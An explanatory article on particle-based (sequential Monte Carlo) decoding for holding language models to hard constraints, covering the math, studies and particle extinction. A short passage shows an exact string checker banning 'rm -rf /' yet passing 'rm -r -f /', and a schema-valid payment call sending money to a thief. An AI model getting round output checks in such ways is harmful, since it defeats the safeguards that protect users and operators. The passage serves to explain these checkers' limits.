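# Can Particle-Based Decoding Reliably Enforce Hard Safety Constraints on Language Models?

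## What does it mean to condition a language model on a hard safety constraint?

A large language model generates text by repeatedly computing a probability for each possible next piece of text and drawing one at random. Companies shape those probabilities mainly through training, which can make a harmful output rare but does not bring its probability to zero. Some developers therefore add a program that checks the text against a rule during generation, and only text that passes reaches the user. Particle-based decoding, which statisticians call sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), is one such method. It runs many partial outputs side by side, dropping bad ones and copying good ones. It is designed to draw from the model's own probability distribution restricted to outputs that pass the check. "Conditioning" means drawing from a distribution restricted in this way.

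The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, note that a modern model's vocabulary often exceeds 100,000 of them. At each step the model takes in the prompt and all the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The decoder, the code that turns these probabilities into text, draws one token, appends it and repeats until it draws a special end token or hits a length limit. The probability of a whole output y, made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, is therefore a product:

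p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Ordinary decoding never revises earlier tokens, so each token is fixed before the rest of the output is generated. This causes most of the difficulty discussed below.

### The constraint and the distribution it defines

A hard constraint is a yes-or-no condition that every returned output must meet. The function b(y) equals 1 if the output y passes and 0 if it fails. The checker is the program or classifier that computes b(y).

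Never returning a failing output is, on its own, an easy demand. As Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, point out, a model that only ever produces one approved sentence would meet it. They therefore add a demand, that the model's distribution should change as little as possible, and arrive at this target:

g(y) = p(y) b(y) / Z, where Z is the sum of p(y) b(y) over all possible outputs

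This g is the conditional distribution. It gives probability zero to every output that fails the checker and divides the model's probability for each output that passes by Z, so that the probabilities sum to one. Z is the acceptance probability, the chance that a single output sampled from the model passes.

Dividing the probability of every valid output by the same number doesn't change the odds between any two of them. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with two sentences about where people first cultivated potatoes. If the model makes "South America" 100 times more likely than "Africa", and both sentences pass the checker, the first is still exactly 100 times more likely under g. So among valid outputs, g preserves what the model has learned about the world. Kim and colleagues also show that, of all distributions that never produce a failing output, g has the smallest Kullback–Leibler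 divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another) from p, and that this divergence is −log Z. When valid outputs are rare, therefore, any method that never produces a failing output must depart far from the model's distribution.

Z, the probability that an output satisfies the constraint, can be very small. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 500 test files for the database program SQLite, and only 2 matched a grammar of the file format. At that rate, getting one valid file takes an average of about 250 attempts (1/Z). Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) emphasize in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* that Z also changes with the prompt, so no single number describes how hard a rule is to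 enforce. If Z is zero for a prompt, the conditional distribution g does not exist, and the only correct response is to return nothing.

The formula for g defines a distribution but not a way to sample from it one token at a time. Kim and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm for doing so exists in general.

### Two possible beginnings

For example, suppose the model starts its output with token A with probability 0.9 or token B with probability 0.1. Neither token breaks any rule by itself. The rest of the output is valid with probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B.

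| First token | Probability under the model | Chance of ending valid | Product | Probability under g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 1/11 ≈ 0.091 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 10/11 ≈ 0.909 |
| Total | 1 | | Z = 0.099 | 1 |

An ordinary output passes with probability 0.099. Outputs starting with B make up 0.090/0.099, or 10/11, of those that pass. Conditioning therefore nearly reverses the odds on the first choice, from nine to one in favor of A to ten to one in favor of B.

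The same calculation applies at every later step. Let h be the probability that a partial output ends up valid if the model continues it by ordinary sampling. The correct probability of a next token is then the model's probability for it, times h after the token, divided by h before it. For B this is 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.099, again 10/11. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues give this formula for grammars and credit it to earlier work by Park and colleagues. The difficulty is h, because computing it exactly requires summing over every possible continuation. In the toy example, the two values are simply given.

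A decoder that intervenes only when a token would immediately break the rule leaves the first choice unchanged, because A is allowed. It starts with A 90% of the time and then has to force the text into the 1% of continuations that pass. Every output may be valid, but A will open nine in ten of them when it should open one in eleven. The forced endings also tend to read badly, because the model assigns them low probability.

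*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model continues "The Fed says" under the rule that no word may have more than five letters. Blocking only immediate violations produced "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg", which left the model partway through "mortgage" with no good way to continue. The mistake came several words before any letter was illegal. Kim and colleagues give an example closer to a content rule. To avoid the word "malaria" properly, a sampler must already make a beginning such as "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" less likely, although nothing in it is forbidden.

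### Hard constraints and soft preferences

Much of the work on steering models uses a more general target, p(y) φ(y) / Z, where φ is any non-negative score for a finished output. Zhao and colleagues note that φ can come from a model of human preferences. A hard constraint is the special case in which φ takes only the values 0 and 1, as *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) states. If φ is positive everywhere, the constraint is soft, meaning it shifts probability toward higher-scoring outputs without excluding any.

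In the toy case, if valid outputs score 100 and invalid ones score 1, the valid outputs have a total weight of 0.099 × 100 = 9.9 and the invalid ones 0.901, so about 8% of outputs still break the rule. Raising the score for valid outputs to 10,000 reduces this to about one in 1,100. That rate may be fine for tone or politeness, but a system that answers millions of requests would still produce thousands of violations, and a user who can retry will eventually see one.

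Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on chosen examples or rewards, imposes a soft preference. Kim and colleagues observe that standard fine-tuning never sets any token's probability to exactly zero, so the fine-tuned model can still produce anything the original could. One advantage of soft preferences is that they remain well defined when a prompt has no valid output, whereas a hard constraint leaves nothing to return.

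### Three separate promises

"Enforcing" a constraint can mean several things, and arguments about decoding methods often go wrong by sliding from one to another. Three promises are worth keeping apart:

- **Validity:** every returned output passes the checker.
- **Fidelity:** the returned outputs follow the conditional distribution g.
- **Availability:** the method returns an output within its compute budget.

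Kim and colleagues use nearly the same three properties. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues combine validity and availability into one property, producing a valid sample in the time allowed. For safety, it seems better to separate them, because a missed deadline only leaves the user without an answer, while an invalid output may do what the rule was meant to prevent.

A method can guarantee that its outputs are valid even if they do not follow g. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) gives an example for rules that can be checked by a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads text symbol by symbol and accepts or rejects it. The method multiplies the model's probability for each next token by an estimate of the chance of finishing validly (h in the toy case). Those estimates may be badly wrong, in which case the outputs do not follow g. But at the last token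 the estimate is exactly 1 or 0, depending on whether the finished string passes, so a failing string has probability zero. The proof assumes that at every step some token keeps a positive weight, so it does not establish that the method can return an output. Validity alone is easy to guarantee, since any procedure achieves it by withholding outputs that fail a final check, and a program that never returns anything also satisfies it.

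A system can also guarantee availability alone. An ordinary fine-tuned model always answers, but there is no guarantee that the answer passes or that the model's distribution is close to g.

Exact fidelity guarantees validity, because g gives failing outputs no probability, but it doesn't guarantee availability. The standard example is rejection sampling, which draws whole outputs until one passes, so the outputs it returns follow g exactly. At the pass rate of the SQLite files, however, a budget of 100 draws would run out without a passing output about two-thirds of the time.

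Most practical methods sample from g only approximately, which does not guarantee valid outputs. A common measure of the error is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. A sampler that follows g 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise returns a forbidden output has a total variation distance of 0.001 from g. Most statisticians would call that excellent, but the sampler would break the rule about 1,000 times in a million requests. Its outputs would therefore still need to be checked. A guarantee of convergence in the limit does not remove this need either. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) warn in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* that the early samples of methods with only such a guarantee, including SMC, can be arbitrarily biased.

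Commercial services already have to choose between these promises. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documents a feature that holds Claude models to a JSON schema, a machine-readable description of the fields a piece of data must have and their types. The page guarantees compliance "in most cases" and lists the exceptions. If a response reaches its token limit, the service returns the incomplete text with a flag. Developers can discard flagged responses, which preserves validity but reduces availability, or use them, which does the reverse. The service does not flag another exception, in which the output differs in capitalization from the fixed strings the schema allows. The difference will usually be trivial, but the output is still invalid and will cause errors in a program that compares strings exactly.

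### What a checker can and cannot decide

How much this conditioning helps with safety depends on b. Some rules can be expressed exactly as a program. For example, a text search can check the rule "The output must not contain this string". Rules on tool calls, the structured requests a model uses to make other software act, are often just as exact. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* guarantees that the inputs to a tool match their schema, but schema systems differ in what they can express. A rule such as "transfer no more than 500 dollars" is trivial to check, but Anthropic's feature does not support numerical maximums, so a developer would need a separate check. The equivalent feature described in OpenAI's *Structured outputs* does support them.

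Rules about sequences of actions can also be exact. *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (2026) describes an agent that must never use its test data during training. The rule is written in temporal logic, a notation for specifying when events may happen. If the model makes a choice that violates the rule, the software catches it and has the model generate another.

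The constraint "contains no dangerous advice" is different because no program computes it exactly. Whether advice is dangerous depends on who reads it, what they already know and facts outside the text. In practice, a classifier, usually another neural network, replaces the rule, and b(y) = 1 means that the classifier's score is on the safe side of a threshold. The formulas above still hold, but they now describe the model conditioned on the classifier's output, including its mistakes.

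An output can pass an exact checker and still be unsafe. If a coding agent is banned from outputting the string "rm -rf /", a command to delete everything on a Unix machine, the checker can detect that string without error and still pass "rm -r -f /", which requests the same deletion. Likewise, a call to a payment tool can match its schema in every field and send the money to a thief. OpenAI's documentation notes that outputs that fit the schema can still contain mistakes.

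A safe reply can also break the schema. The safest reply to a request for help with a crime may be a refusal in plain words, which is not valid JSON. Both companies let the refusal through in such cases. A developer who uses a custom checker has to decide explicitly whether a refusal passes. If it does, then on a prompt where nearly every other output fails, g consists almost entirely of refusals. If it doesn't, conditioning removes the refusals and leaves only the other outputs that pass.

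## How does particle-based decoding work, and what does it promise?

Sampling exactly from the conditional distribution g requires h, the chance that each partial output will lead to a valid complete output, which nobody can compute for a real model. Sequential Monte Carlo replaces that calculation with N weighted partial outputs, called particles. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) traces the technique to the particle filters of the 1990s, which estimate a hidden state, such as an aircraft's position, from noisy measurements.

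### The algorithm

Every particle starts as an empty text with weight 1. The algorithm then repeats three steps until every text has ended:

1. Extend. For each unfinished particle, draw the next token from a distribution q, called the proposal. The simplest choice of q is the model's own distribution p.
2. Reweight. Multiply the particle's weight by the correction given below.
3. Resample. Draw N particles, with replacement, in proportion to their weights. These replace the old particles, and each takes the average of the old weights.

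The correction in the second step is a product of two ratios:

new weight = old weight × [p(token | text so far) / q(token | text so far)] × [ψ(text with the token) / ψ(text so far)]

The first ratio corrects for the difference between the proposal and the model. If q draws a token twice as often as p would, that token halves the weight. In the second ratio, ψ is a twisting function, or twist, which scores a partial text by estimating its chance of ending valid. This ratio raises the weight when a new token increases that score. When a particle reaches its end token, b(y) replaces the new score, so an output that fails the checker ends with a weight of exactly zero.

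Each score appears in the numerator at one step and in the denominator at the next, so the scores cancel over a whole text, leaving p(y) b(y) / q(y). The twist affects which particles survive the middle of the run but doesn't change the distribution the algorithm targets. This holds if the twist is zero only for partial texts that no continuation can make valid, and if the proposal gives some probability to every valid output. If either condition fails, the algorithm can never return some valid outputs, however many particles it runs.

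Resampling makes the population less varied, because copies of one particle share the same beginning. Most implementations therefore resample only when the weights are very uneven. They measure this by the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It equals N when all weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight.

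At the end, the algorithm draws one particle in proportion to the final weights and returns its text.

### One run with four particles

In the earlier example, the model starts with A with probability 0.9 and with B with probability 0.1, and the text ends valid with probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. Suppose that the proposal is the model itself and that a rough scoring program gives A a score of 0.1 and B a score of 0.9. The score for B is right, while the score for A is ten times too high. Here is one possible run:

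| Particle | First token | Weight | After resampling | Weight | Finished text | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.1 | B | 0.3 | passes | 1/3 |
| 2 | A | 0.1 | A | 0.3 | fails | 0 |
| 3 | B | 0.9 | B | 0.3 | passes | 1/3 |
| 4 | A | 0.1 | B | 0.3 | passes | 1/3 |

The first four draws give three As and one B, which happens in 29% of runs. The effective sample size is 1.44/0.84, or about 1.7, and a typical rule is to resample when it falls below 2. B holds 0.9 of the total weight of 1.2, so each new particle has a three-quarters chance of being a copy of B. After resampling, this run has three copies of B and one A, each with the average weight of 0.3.

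The model then completes the texts. A valid B text gets a weight of 0.3 × 1/0.9, or 1/3. The text starting with A fails and gets a weight of zero, so the algorithm returns one of the three B texts. If the A text had passed, its weight would have been 0.3 × 1/0.1 = 3, nine times that of a valid B text. The larger weight compensates for the low score that made A unlikely to survive resampling.

### The product form

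Lew and colleagues, who brought this approach to large language models under the name SMC steering, write such problems as a Feynman–Kac model. The model consists of a starting text, a random rule for extending it, and a non-negative score for each extension, called a potential. The target probability of a finished text is proportional to the probability that the rule produces it, times the product of its potentials. For a hard constraint, the potential is 1 as long as some valid completion remains and 0 once none does. A single zero makes the whole product zero, so a text that violates the constraint has a target probability of zero.

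Different pairs of extension rule and potential can produce the same target. Lew and colleagues show that the rule can also mask forbidden tokens, in which case the potential has to be the total probability that the model gave to the permitted ones. The potential is still needed when every extension is legal, because masking alone does not correct for how unlikely the permitted tokens were. If the permitted tokens after "mortg" under the five-letter rule had a combined probability of only 0.001, for example, the particle's weight would fall a thousandfold, and resampling would almost certainly drop it in favor of a text whose permitted continuations were more likely.

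### Estimating the acceptance probability

The average of the final weights estimates Z. In the run above, it is (1/3 + 0 + 1/3 + 1/3)/4, or 0.25. *Graphical model inference* (2019) gives an equivalent formula that multiplies the average weight corrections from each step, here 0.3 × 0.833.

The true value is 0.099, so this run overestimates it by a wide margin. The estimate is nevertheless unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible runs is exactly Z:

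| Bs among the first four tokens | Chance | Average estimate of Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6561 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.2916 | 0.2325 |
| 2 | 0.0486 | 0.4550 |
| 3 | 0.0036 | 0.6775 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.9000 |
| All runs | 1 | 0.0990 |

The estimate of Z is unbiased because no step changes the expected total weight of any group of outputs, relative to what the target assigns to it. When the algorithm extends a particle, the ratio p/q corrects for sampling from q instead of p. When it resamples, a particle with three times the average weight gets three copies on average, each with the average weight, so the expected total stays the same. Once the texts are complete, the expected average weight is the sum of p(y) b(y) over all outputs, which is Z. *Filtering Variational Objectives* (2017) reaches the same conclusion by treating a whole run, with all its draws and copies, as a single sample whose weight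 is the estimate. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) notes that the result also holds for algorithms that resample only when the weights are uneven.

An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong in a single run. In this example, two runs in three never draw a B, and nearly all of those runs produce an estimate of zero.

### What holds for any number of particles

The estimate of Z is unbiased for any number of particles N. Lew and colleagues state more generally that any weighted average over the particles has the correct expected value, up to a constant factor.

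Validity also holds for any N, even with a poor proposal or twist. A particle that breaks an exactly checked constraint ends with weight zero, so a draw in proportion to weight cannot pick it while another particle has a positive weight. This requires the checker to run on the complete text and the program to return nothing if every weight is zero, a state called extinction. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* departs from this when evaluating its rejection-sampling baseline. When no text in a run reached its end token, the evaluation used the unfinished text with the highest weight. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a safety system that did the same would release text without a final check.

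This promise comes from the final check, as it does with any decoder that withholds failing outputs. The particles are meant to help with the other two promises, by making a valid text at the end more likely and by bringing the distribution of returned texts closer to g.

Fidelity holds only in the limit. Under mild conditions, the distribution of the returned text approaches g as N grows, but at any fixed N it generally differs from g. The algorithm returns a text with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight. Both quantities are right on average, but their ratio usually isn't. With four particles and the scores above, about 8% of the returned texts start with A, compared with 9.1% under g. All the returned texts are valid, but about 63% of runs return nothing, which neither guarantee rules out. A later section covers mathematical bounds on the error at a given N.

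### SMC steering in practice

Lew and colleagues changed the standard algorithm in two ways to suit language models. Particles often share long beginnings, so the first change saves computation by storing the model's intermediate results in a tree of tokens and processing each shared beginning only once.

The second change keeps the particles different from one another. Ordinary resampling makes identical copies, which is wasteful when a deterministic check gives each copy the same weight. SMC steering makes K copies of each unfinished particle, extends each copy separately, and then cuts the enlarged set back to N without choosing any member twice. It adjusts the weights so that the estimate of Z stays unbiased. It needs a similar amount of computation to beam search, an older method that keeps the several most probable partial texts at each step. But beam search looks for the single most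 probable text, which favors very short ones. For the prompt "The Fed says", beam search with a wide beam found the completion "no", while SMC steering under the five-letter rule produced a text that starts "it will buy $100B in debt per month".

The evidence in that 2023 workshop paper is mostly demonstrations like this one. Its one quantitative comparison concerned text that had to be likely under two prompts at once. Over 10 runs per setting, a proposal that combined both prompts did better than one that used only the first, although both had the same target. Lew and colleagues conclude that the proposal should be as close to the target as possible, and the later studies support this.

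### Cheap and expensive checks

In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a general architecture and tested it at a larger scale. They sort the potentials by how long each takes to evaluate. The software can evaluate a fast potential, such as whether the text could still become a grammatical database query, for every token in the vocabulary at every step. A fast potential goes into the proposal as a mask, with the weight correction described above. A slow potential, such as running a piece of code, would take too long to evaluate for tens of thousands of candidate tokens, so the software applies it once per particle, after drawing the token, and it acts as a twist. A step can also be longer than one token. For Python, each particle grows by a full line before the weights change, because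 half a line of code can't run.

They tested four tasks, each with its own computationally intensive check. The first was translating a description of a goal into a formal planning language, where the check simulated a known correct plan and tested whether the result matched the stated goal. The second was writing Python for data analysis, where the check ran the partial program on a test case and looked for errors. The third was translating questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries, where the check tested whether each column belonged to the table named in the query. The fourth was writing drug-like molecules in a chemical notation, where the check applied rules about chemical bonds.

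The table gives average scores with 10 particles, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for Python and 8-billion-parameter Llama models for the rest. Scores are accuracies, except for molecules, which are scored on a standard measure of drug-likeness. The Python task used no grammar mask because the model already wrote grammatical code.

| Task | Model alone | Grammar mask | Mask, then rerank by expensive check | All weights, no resampling | Full SMC |
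|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning goals | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.289 | 0.257 | 0.419 |
| Python | 0.213 | – | – | 0.346 | 0.407 |
| SQL | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.581 | 0.618 | 0.620 |
| Molecules | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.392 | 0.404 | 0.577 |

Full SMC has the highest score on every task, but the source of the gain varies. Resampling accounts for much of the gain on planning goals, Python and molecules, and for essentially none on SQL. SMC with only the grammar check reached 0.401 on planning goals, so the compute-intensive check added little there. The same version reached only 0.205 on molecules, where most of the improvement depended on the compute-intensive check. Correcting the weights for masking made a modest difference. Loula and colleagues suggest masking may distort the output less in these tasks than in ordinary prose.

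SMC also needed fewer particles. On molecules it scored 0.552 with 5 particles, while the version without resampling scored 0.389 with 50. Increasing the number of particles from 5 to 50 raised the score on planning goals from 0.319 to 0.611 but barely improved it on SQL. The computationally intensive checks added at most about 30 milliseconds per token on average. A 1-billion-parameter model with SMC scored 0.517 on molecules, while the 8-billion-parameter model alone scored 0.132.

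None of these scores measures how often outputs satisfy the constraint. A query can be grammatical, name only columns that exist and still answer the wrong question, so the score of 0.620 doesn't mean that 38% of the queries violated the constraint.

Loula and colleagues also measured fidelity directly, by estimating how far each method's outputs were from the target distribution. Masking without weight correction was significantly further away in all four domains. This is useful evidence that the method improves fidelity with only 10 particles, but it comes from one representative problem per domain. Under hard constraints, there is always some chance that every particle fails, which can make the usual measure of distance infinite. They therefore measured versions of the algorithms that start again after such a failure, so their fidelity results leave out the effect of those failures.

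### Sentence structure and grammar lessons

The choice of proposal mattered most in a test on English syntax. In *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025) gave models a parse tree, a diagram of a sentence's grammatical structure, with the words left blank, and had them write a sentence with that structure. They scored the results by F1, which measures how well the sentence's structure matches the requested one, with 100 as a perfect match. Without steering, GPT2-large scored 12.31 and Llama3-8B scored 35.33. With SMC, both reached about 93.

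Those gains depended on a proposal that already contained information about the syntax, because it combined the language model with a small model that predicts words from their parts of speech. This proposal needed only 6 particles. With the plain language model as the proposal and 20 particles, GPT2-large reached only 28.26. Xefteri and colleagues explain that plain sampling needs a number of particles proportional to 1/Z, which is impractical when valid sentences are rare. The better proposal also restricted the vocabulary, which made the sentences more repetitive, especially for GPT2-large.

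The condition in this study was soft, because a neural network gave each sentence a probability of having the requested structure and no program excluded every mismatch. The algorithm also stopped at a fixed number of words, sometimes before it had formed a coherent sentence. An F1 score of 93 is a large improvement for a style requirement, but it does not show whether SMC can exclude a forbidden output.

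*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* comes closer to a hard constraint. Its models played an English tutor who had to use a particular construction, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing". As the model wrote, a simple pattern search rewarded cues such as the word "enjoy", and once the text was complete, a parser checked for the full construction. With a detailed prompt, a model with 0.5 billion parameters used the construction 58% of the time with one particle and 98% with eight. The best earlier result was 96%, from a model 140 times larger.

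Drawing eight complete replies from the small model and rejecting those that failed the parser reached 82.4%, so guidance during generation made a difference. Guidance mattered much less for an 8-billion-parameter model, which rarely missed the construction even without it.

The tutor succeeded less often when it had to satisfy several conditions at once. With 32 particles, the 8-billion-parameter model produced 86.6% of the requested constructions when each reply required one, and 68.2% when each required six. A separate language model judged these results, so a miss could mean that no particle passed the parser or that the parser and the judge disagreed. Generation also slowed to 60 words per minute with 32 particles in the tutoring task, below the 70 to 90 used in the paper as a language learner's reading speed.

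The system also always returned the particle with the highest weight instead of sampling one in proportion to weight. The output is still valid as long as the highest weight is positive, but the outputs are no longer guaranteed to approach the conditional distribution as N grows.

### What the studies tested

None of these four studies tested a safety constraint. Lew and colleagues mention "Do not reveal this prompt" as an instruction that models tend to violate, but their demonstrations concern word length, filling gaps and combining prompts. Loula and colleagues tested formats and task-specific checks, and the other two studies tested syntax and teaching goals. In this line of work, the 2024 paper by Zhao and colleagues, which uses learned twists, comes closest to testing a safety constraint. *Sampling for Quality* lists control of toxic text among its tasks.

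The algorithm would treat an exact safety rule like any other check. In the SQL task, for example, a developer could add a test that gives zero weight to any query that deletes a table, and the validity argument would apply unchanged. The success rates are much harder to generalize to safety rules, because in nearly all of these experiments the prompt asked for the kind of output the checker would accept, while a user who wants a forbidden output will write a prompt that makes acceptable ones rare. Xefteri and colleagues also warn that steering a model toward one property can unintentionally make harmful outputs more likely, since the checker tests only that property.

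## What happens when no particle satisfies the constraint?

In the four-particle example above, about 63% of runs end in extinction, meaning that every particle has weight zero. Extinction is easy to confuse with two milder problems.

### Degeneracy, shared ancestry and extinction

The mildest problem is weight degeneracy, in which a few particles hold nearly all the weight. In symbols, the effective sample size (ESS) that measures it is:

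ESS = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²)

If one particle out of ten has weight 1 and the other nine have weight 0.01, the ESS is about 1.2, so the ten particles are worth little more than one.

Resampling fixes this, but copying particles reduces ancestral diversity. In the earlier run, resampling produced three copies of the only B. The ESS rose from 1.7 back to 4, but the four particles now had only two ancestors. Lindsten (2025), in a lecture on particle filters, calls this path degeneracy and suggests resampling only when the ESS is low and using resampling methods that add less randomness. Without such measures, diversity falls quickly. Even when all the weights are equal, one round of random resampling with 32 particles leaves about 12 of them with no copy. If the algorithm resampled after every token, all 32 particles would on average share a single ancestor about 60 tokens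 back. At the end of a 1,000-token output, they would typically differ only in the last few dozen tokens.

Resampling can't fix extinction, where every particle has zero weight, because it draws particles in proportion to their weights and needs at least one to be positive. Loula and colleagues assume that once a check scores a partial text at zero, every extension of it also scores zero, so a failed text can't recover later. Extinction can happen with a yes-or-no check, which can set every weight to zero at once, but not with soft scores that are always positive.

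With yes-or-no weights, the ESS is the number of surviving particles. If 20 of 32 pass, the formula gives 20²/20, or 20. A high ESS therefore means only that many particles have passed so far. If the checker in the A/B example runs only on finished texts, every weight stays at 1 and the ESS stays at N until the last step, when all the weights may drop to zero together. Shared ancestry makes this more likely, because resampling may have filled the population with copies of one text that has no valid ending. Every particle will then fail at the last step, even though the ESS was N until that point.

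### How likely extinction is

If the decoder checks the constraint only at the end and uses the model itself as the proposal, N particles are N independent outputs. Each fails with probability 1 − 0.099 = 0.901, so all of them fail with probability 0.901^N. That is 66% for 4 particles, 19% for 16 and 0.13% for 64. Reducing this probability to one in a million would take 133 particles, or about 3,450 for the SQLite files mentioned earlier, of which 0.4% were valid.

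With four particles, the rough scores in the earlier example lower the 66% only to 63%, because most runs never draw a B and resampling can only copy existing texts.

The numbers look very different when the checker can also reject partial texts. Suppose an output takes 1,000 steps, each of 32 particles survives each step independently with the same probability, and the algorithm refills the population from the survivors every time:

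| Chance that a particle survives one step | Chance that all 32 fail at one step | Chance of extinction within 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 1 in 4.3 million |
| 0.1 | 3.4% | virtually certain |

A moderate increase in compute can make extinction much less likely. With 32 particles and a survival rate of 0.1, the population lasts 29 steps on average. Increasing the population to 110 particles would cut the chance of extinction over the whole output to about 1%.

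In the row for 0.5, a single ordinary output has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹ of surviving all 1,000 steps, so a method that checks only finished outputs has almost no chance of finding a valid one. With regular checks and resampling, 32 particles almost always succeed.

Real outputs will differ from this calculation because particles with a common ancestor tend to fail together and the survival rate changes from step to step. If each particle has a 0.001 probability of surviving one particular step, all 32 fail there 97% of the time, however easy the other 999 steps are.

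For some rules, a warning sign is available before the weights reach zero. Lipkin and colleagues point out that when a decoder masks forbidden tokens, a low total probability for the permitted ones means that valid continuations have become hard to sample. This sign is available only for rules that can be checked quickly enough on candidate tokens, and it covers only the next token. Slower checks can still eliminate every particle without warning.

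### Sampling until enough particles survive

One remedy is to let the number of attempts vary. Jasra, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *The Alive Particle Filter*, analyze an algorithm for yes-or-no weights that cannot go extinct. In terms of text, each step works as follows:

1. Pick one of the surviving texts at random.
2. Extend it and run the check.
3. Keep the new text if it passes and discard it if it fails.
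4. Repeat until N texts have passed.

The filter then drops the last text that passed and continues with the other N − 1, which keeps the estimate of Z unbiased. If a step took T attempts, N/T overestimates the survival rate on average, because the filter always stops on a success. Jasra and colleagues use (N − 1)/(T − 1) instead and prove that the product of these ratios over all the steps equals Z on average. For example, if the filter draws whole texts in the A/B example until two have passed, 2/T averages 0.164, while 1/(T − 1) averages exactly 0.099, the true value of Z.

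Picking a new ancestor for every attempt also helps the filter avoid getting stuck on one text. Jasra and colleagues note that if the filter instead retried each text until it found a valid extension, some texts could take prohibitively long, even when valid extensions are easy to find across the population as a whole.

Language model decoders usually need weights other than 0 and 1, because they correct for the proposal and use twists. *Probabilistic programming for birth-death models of evolution using an alive particle filter* (Kudlicka, Murray and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to such weights. This version keeps resampling and extending a particle until its weight is positive, and uses one extra particle to keep the estimate unbiased. When no weight is ever zero, it takes almost no more computation than an ordinary particle filter, so it could plausibly replace the standard algorithm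 in a decoder.

Sampling until enough texts survive makes the running time random. With a survival rate of 0.1, getting 32 survivors takes 320 attempts per step on average, ten times the usual work. That seems reasonable when the alternative is near-certain extinction. But the number of attempts has no upper limit, and if every text in the pool has reached a dead end that the checker has not yet detected, the loop never finishes. Sherlock, Golightly and Lee (2026) warn that even the expected running time can be infinite, in *Robust, partially alive particle Metropolis-Hastings via The Frankenfilter*.

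Jasra and colleagues prove that the filter's error stays bounded however many steps it runs. Their proof assumes that a particle in any state has at least some fixed chance of surviving the next step, and they describe their assumptions as exceptionally strong. For text, this survival assumption is often false because a sentence can easily reach a point from which no valid ending exists.

### Putting a limit on the attempts

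A deployed system needs a deadline, and Sherlock and colleagues describe the usual fix, a hard cutoff. If the filter reaches a maximum number of attempts at any step, it stops and reports an estimate of zero. This biases the estimate downward, because many of the abandoned runs would eventually have produced a small positive estimate. If the filter in the A/B example aims for two valid texts and has a cutoff of 16 attempts, its estimate of Z averages 0.076 instead of 0.099.

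The bias can be large. Sherlock and colleagues estimated the death rate in a simulated population from 50 observations, the last two of which they had deliberately made unusual. The exact method gave an estimate 1.28 times the rate used in the simulation. The alive filter gave 2.14 times that rate with a cutoff of 10,000 attempts and 1.26 times with a cutoff of a million, but the run with the higher cutoff took 5,899 seconds.

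Their replacement, the Frankenfilter, gave 1.28 with a limit of 10,000 attempts and took 799 seconds. If the filter reaches its target number of successes, it leaves the last attempt out of the estimate, as before. If it reaches the limit first, it divides the successes so far by all the attempts and continues with whatever survivors it has. Sherlock and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any limit. In the A/B example it averages exactly 0.099.

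Keeping the survivors also makes an output more likely. With a target of two survivors and a limit of 16 attempts, the hard cutoff abandons 55% of runs, many of which have already found a valid text. The Frankenfilter returns nothing only when all 16 attempts fail, which happens in 19% of runs, the same rate as ordinary SMC with 16 particles in this example. The Frankenfilter limits the running time and removes the bias, but extinction can still occur.

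The tuning advice from Sherlock and colleagues is also hard to apply to text. They recommend aiming for about as many successes at each step as there are steps, which means about 1,000 survivors for a 1,000-token output with a check after every token. That number is meant to give an accurate estimate of Z, and a decoder that needs only one valid text could use far fewer. They also suggest setting the limit on attempts at around ten times the expected number, which has to come from a trial run and, for a language model, changes with every prompt. None of these three papers tests its filter on a language model, so how well the methods would work there is unknown.

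### Splitting a rare event into stages

Multilevel splitting makes extinction less likely by copying particles that have made partial progress. Suppose that only one text in 1,000 satisfies the constraint. If 32 particles run independently to the end, there is about a 3% chance that at least one satisfies it. Now suppose that two intermediate milestones divide the task into three stages, and a particle has a one-in-ten chance of completing each stage. If the algorithm replaces the particles that miss a milestone with copies of those that reach it, the chance of success rises to about 90% with the same 32 particles.

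*LatticeBridge* (Alpay and Kilictas, 2026) uses this idea to generate texts that must contain up to three given phrases. The program tracks how much of each phrase a partial text already contains. Every 12 tokens, it ranks 96 particles by their weights and by how much is still missing, then refills the population with copies of the top 20%. Between rankings, it runs SMC with a twist function that rewards progress toward the phrases.

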